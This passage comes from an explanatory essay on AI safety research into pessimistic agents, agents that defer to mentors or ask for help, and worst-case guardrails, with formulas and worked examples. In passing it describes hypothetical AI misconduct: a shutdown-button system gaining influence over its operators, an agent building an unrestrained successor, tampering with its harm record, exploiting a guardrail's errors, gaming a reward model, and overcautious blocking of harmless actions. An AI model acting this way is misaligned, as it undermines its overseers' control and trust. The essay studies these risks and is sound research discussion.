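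$$\frac{L}{1-\gamma}\ln\frac1w,$$

where $\gamma$ is the weight the agent gives to a reward one step later. If $L$ is 1,000, $\gamma$ is 0.99 and $w$ is one in a thousand, the limit is about 690,000 steps. Protection against events that take one more bit to describe doubles $L$, and so doubles this limit. The real number of handovers may be far smaller, but only experiments can show that, and Ebtekar and Cohen say they are still needed.

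The agent plans as if no mentor will interrupt it. This resembles an older proposal for making AI systems accept a shutdown button, in which the system reasons as if nobody will press it. Such a system might notice that its operators expect the button to work, and try to gain influence over them. Ebtekar and Cohen expect their agent to be more robust because the handover comes from its own estimates. They also describe an unsolved problem: the agent might build a successor without the handcuffs, and a mentor who then took control of the original might be unable to stop the successor.

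### Asking for help in unfamiliar situations

In *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024) do without world-models, because Bayesian updating over them takes too much computation. In their setting, each action has some chance of avoiding catastrophe, and the agent tries to maximise the product of these chances over its whole life. The average chance would be misleading, because an agent that runs a 0.1% risk at each step averages a 99.9% chance of avoiding catastrophe per step but has only about a 0.005% chance of getting through 10,000 steps.

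In general, an agent that asks for help on a shrinking share of its steps is almost certain to cause a catastrophe eventually, even if its mentor never would. The proof divides the possible situations into many small regions. Knowing the right action in one region doesn't help to find the right action in the next, so an agent that seldom asks must guess in most regions, and the small risks add up.

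The positive result needs two assumptions. One is that the mentor's policy belongs to a known class that an ordinary learner could learn if mistakes were harmless. The other is that knowledge transfers between similar situations, which Plaut and colleagues call local generalization. If $m(x)$ is the mentor's action in situation $x$, and $\mu(x,a)$ is the chance that action $a$ avoids catastrophe there, then for some constant $\lambda$

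$$|\mu(x,m(x))-\mu(x,m(x'))|\le\lambda\,\lVert x-x'\rVert.$$

Following advice meant for a different situation $x'$ changes the risk by at most $\lambda$ times the distance between $x'$ and the current situation. For example, a doctor's advice about a 3 mm spot on an X-ray should be nearly as good for a 3.1 mm spot.

The agent runs an ordinary learning algorithm, which proposes an action. The agent takes that action if the mentor chose it in a similar earlier situation, and otherwise asks the mentor. It also occasionally asks at random, so that the learning algorithm gets feedback. The learning algorithm keeps mistakes rare, and the similarity check keeps each one small. As the planned lifetime gets longer, with the settings adjusted to match, the agent's total risk of catastrophe approaches the mentor's, and the share of steps at which it asks approaches zero.

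Because avoiding catastrophe is easy for an agent that does nothing useful, the 2025 paper adds ordinary rewards. It compares the agent's reward over its whole run with what the mentor would have earned from the same start, so an agent in Hell no longer gets a perfect score. Plaut and colleagues prove that the average shortfall in reward and the share of steps on which the agent asks the mentor a question both still go to zero.

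They go to zero very slowly when situations have many features. With $n$ features and $T$ steps, the limit on the number of questions grows as

$$T^{\frac{2n+1}{2n+2}}.$$

If we ignore constants, an agent with one feature would ask a question at about 3% of its first million steps. With ten features, it would ask at 53% of them, and it would need $10^{22}$ steps to bring the share down to 10%. Plaut and colleagues attribute this to the agent having to cover the whole space of situations with questions. They expect a stock of earlier examples would help a lot.

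### A limit on harm from the worst plausible theory

Another approach is to check each action before it happens, without changing the agent. *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) compares the problem to consulting a committee whose members hold different theories, one of which is right. The majority may be wrong about a danger, but if the most worried member thinks an action is safe enough, so does the member with the right theory, whoever that is.

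Members with absurd theories would veto everything, so the rule counts only members whose theories are plausible. It ranks the theories from most to least probable and keeps each one whose probability is at least a fraction $\alpha$ of the combined probability of that theory and all those ranked above it. Take probabilities of 0.90, 0.07 and 0.03 again, and suppose the chance of harm from some action is 0.1%, 20% and 60% under the three theories. The weighted average is 3.3%. With $\alpha=0.05$ the rule keeps the first two theories, because 0.07 is more than 5% of 0.97 but 0.03 is less than 5% of 1, so the estimate of harm is 20%. With $\alpha=0.02$ it keeps all three, and the estimate is 60%. A guardrail with a 5% limit would allow the action if it used the weighted average, as the guardrail for the Scientist AI Predictor does, but would block it if it used either worst-case estimate.

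Bengio and colleagues prove that if $\alpha$ is below $\delta$ times the true theory's prior, there is a probability of at least $1-\delta$ that the true chance of harm never exceeds the estimate, for any action at any time. For a probability of at least 95% when the prior is 1%, $\alpha$ must be below 0.0005.

A test of the rule used a game with ten levers. Each lever had a different average payoff, which the agent could estimate from earlier pulls, but a payoff above a certain level made the machine explode and ended the game. With $\alpha$ close to 0, the guardrail rejected almost every action, so the agent rarely died but earned little. With $\alpha$ close to 1, it rejected few actions and the agent often died. At values in between, it did about as well as a guardrail that averaged over all theories, sometimes slightly better and sometimes slightly worse. The worst-case rule has a guarantee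 that the average lacks, but it did not clearly balance safety and reward better in this game.

The game also shows that limiting the risk of each action separately can leave the total risk high. With a limit of 10% per action, the agent often died even when the guardrail used the true probabilities. An agent that took a 10% risk of death at each of the game's 25 steps would die 93% of the time.

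### If the truth is not among the hypotheses

Every guarantee here requires the agent to consider the right possibilities. The two agents that plan with world-models, and the guardrail, must give the true world some probability at the start. Pessimism does not help if every possibility the agent considers is wrong. For example, the reasoner that knew of only two kinds of coin became so sure of the fair one that its worst case would include only the fair coin unless $\beta$ were within $10^{-18}$ of 1. Including the other coin would not help either, because both were wrong.

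Cohen and Hutter reply that the list can include every world a computer could simulate, which makes the assumption mild. Bengio, in *Towards a Cautious Scientist AI with Convergent Safety Bounds*, proposes a similar approach that uses a neural network to estimate which hypotheses are plausible. If the network wrongly counts a hypothesis as plausible, the system only becomes too cautious. He writes that the serious danger is missing a plausible hypothesis, because sampling from the network will almost never reveal it. He suggests searching for hypotheses beyond those the network rates highly, and making sure it covers every theory people have published, so that it would miss only hypotheses that people have also missed.

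That would cover known hazards. For hazards nobody has thought of, the doom models seem more promising, because they only have to identify the event that comes before the danger, without describing the danger itself.

Doom models could also help if the agent's record of harm becomes unreliable. Bengio and colleagues consider two theories, one about when harm occurs and one about when the system records harm. The two make the same predictions until somebody tampers with the record. If $\alpha$ is small, the guardrail very probably keeps both theories. It can then block the first attempt at tampering if the first theory counts tampering as harm.

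Plaut and colleagues' method doesn't require the true world to be on a list of candidates, but it does require a reliable way to tell whether a situation is familiar. They compare this to a perfect detector of novel inputs, which nobody has. Suppose an agent has seen cats but not dogs, and it measures similarity with the features of a network that never learned to tell them apart. It would match a dog closely to a cat and go ahead without asking for help.

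### Can anyone build them?

Nobody can run the ideal versions of these agents. The Golden Handcuffs agent uses a prior that no computer can calculate. Cohen and Hutter can restrict their agent to world-models that run within fixed limits, and they give an algorithm that approximates the agent, but the algorithm is practical only for very simple sets of models. They hope that good shortcuts for Bayesian reasoning will make pessimism practical too. Ebtekar and Cohen point to research suggesting that neural networks succeed because they roughly approximate Solomonoff's method. If so, developers might adapt existing training to produce a Golden Handcuffs agent.

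Pessimism has already worked in one narrower setting. A language model in preference training can learn to exploit the reward model by giving replies that score highly but that people don't prefer. *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) describes a reward model that developers fine-tune to be pessimistic. Language models trained with an ordinary reward model did much better when training included the KL penalty, but those trained with the pessimistic one did better without it, and gave good replies even though they had moved far from the original model. This is encouraging evidence that a network can learn useful pessimism, but a bad reply in such a test does no lasting damage, and the theorems about unprecedented events do not apply to the trained network.

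Approximation also leaves errors in the guardrail that an agent can exploit. Bengio raised this danger about agents trained separately from their guardrail, and Bengio and colleagues list it among their open problems. A guardrail whose errors are small on average offers little protection against an agent that looks for the largest ones.

The agents that ask for help are the closest to being practical, since they compute distances instead of probabilities over worlds, but Plaut and colleagues say their algorithm is not ready for use. One of its steps, which replaces the class of possible policies with a finite sample, takes a great deal of computation.

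### Is the mentor safe, and is there one?

The agents that defer are only as safe as their mentors. If a mentor causes a disaster once, that disaster counts as a precedent, and the theorems no longer guarantee that the agent won't cause it again. Plaut and colleagues accept this, and write that if nobody can supply a mentor who is almost always safe, it may be better not to use AI for that purpose.

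These designs at least require little of a mentor, who only has to do something safe after taking over. A supervisor who vetoes an agent's bad ideas has to recognise every route to disaster, including routes no person would think of. Cohen and Hutter observe that we might trust people not to cause a complicated disaster by accident, even if we don't trust them to recognise one in advance.

The mentor may not be safe when it takes over in a situation the agent has created. A driver who has never crashed may still crash if the car hands over control at high speed in the middle of a bend. Ebtekar and Cohen recognise that mentors inherit the results of other policies' actions, and call for research on whether they can stay safe in these conditions. An agent that makes thousands of decisions a minute also can't wait for a person's help with half of them, and the theorems guarantee only that its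 requests for help eventually become rare.

The guardrail works without a mentor, but it can only reject actions. In the lever game, the episode ended when the guardrail rejected every action. A surgical robot could not stop so easily in the middle of an operation.

### Good things that have never happened

A rule against unprecedented events applies to good ones too. The first eradication of a disease and the first release of an engineered virus both have short descriptions, so an agent that avoids one for lack of precedent will also avoid the other. Ebtekar and Cohen concede that their agent can't achieve an outcome that takes more skill than any mentor has.

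Cohen and Hutter reply that such an agent can still be very useful. A 99% pessimistic agent should act on any pattern that it can be 99% sure is real, and they think people very often overlook such patterns. The agent could therefore do familiar kinds of work much better than its mentor. That seems right for tasks like scheduling deliveries or controlling a power station, where better performance comes from many small improvements. The argument is less convincing for scientific research, where the aim is often to make something happen for the first time.

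The rule is also less strict than it sounds, because every moment is unprecedented under some description and the agent avoids only events with short descriptions. An intricate new proof or an unusual bridge design may be too complicated to trigger any caution, but so would a disaster that takes a long description. Raising $\beta$ or $L$ extends the guarantee of avoidance to more complicated events, including achievements as well as disasters.

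More adventurous mentors would allow the agent to do more, and Ebtekar and Cohen suggest using powerful AI policies as mentors if formal verification can establish that they are safe. Much of the original problem would then have to be solved for the mentor. Bengio and colleagues leave open how to limit overcaution in their guardrail, since some simple theories will fit any amount of data and still class harmless actions as harmful. They suggest that a mentor could show such actions to be safe, but a person would then have to do anything new before the agent could.
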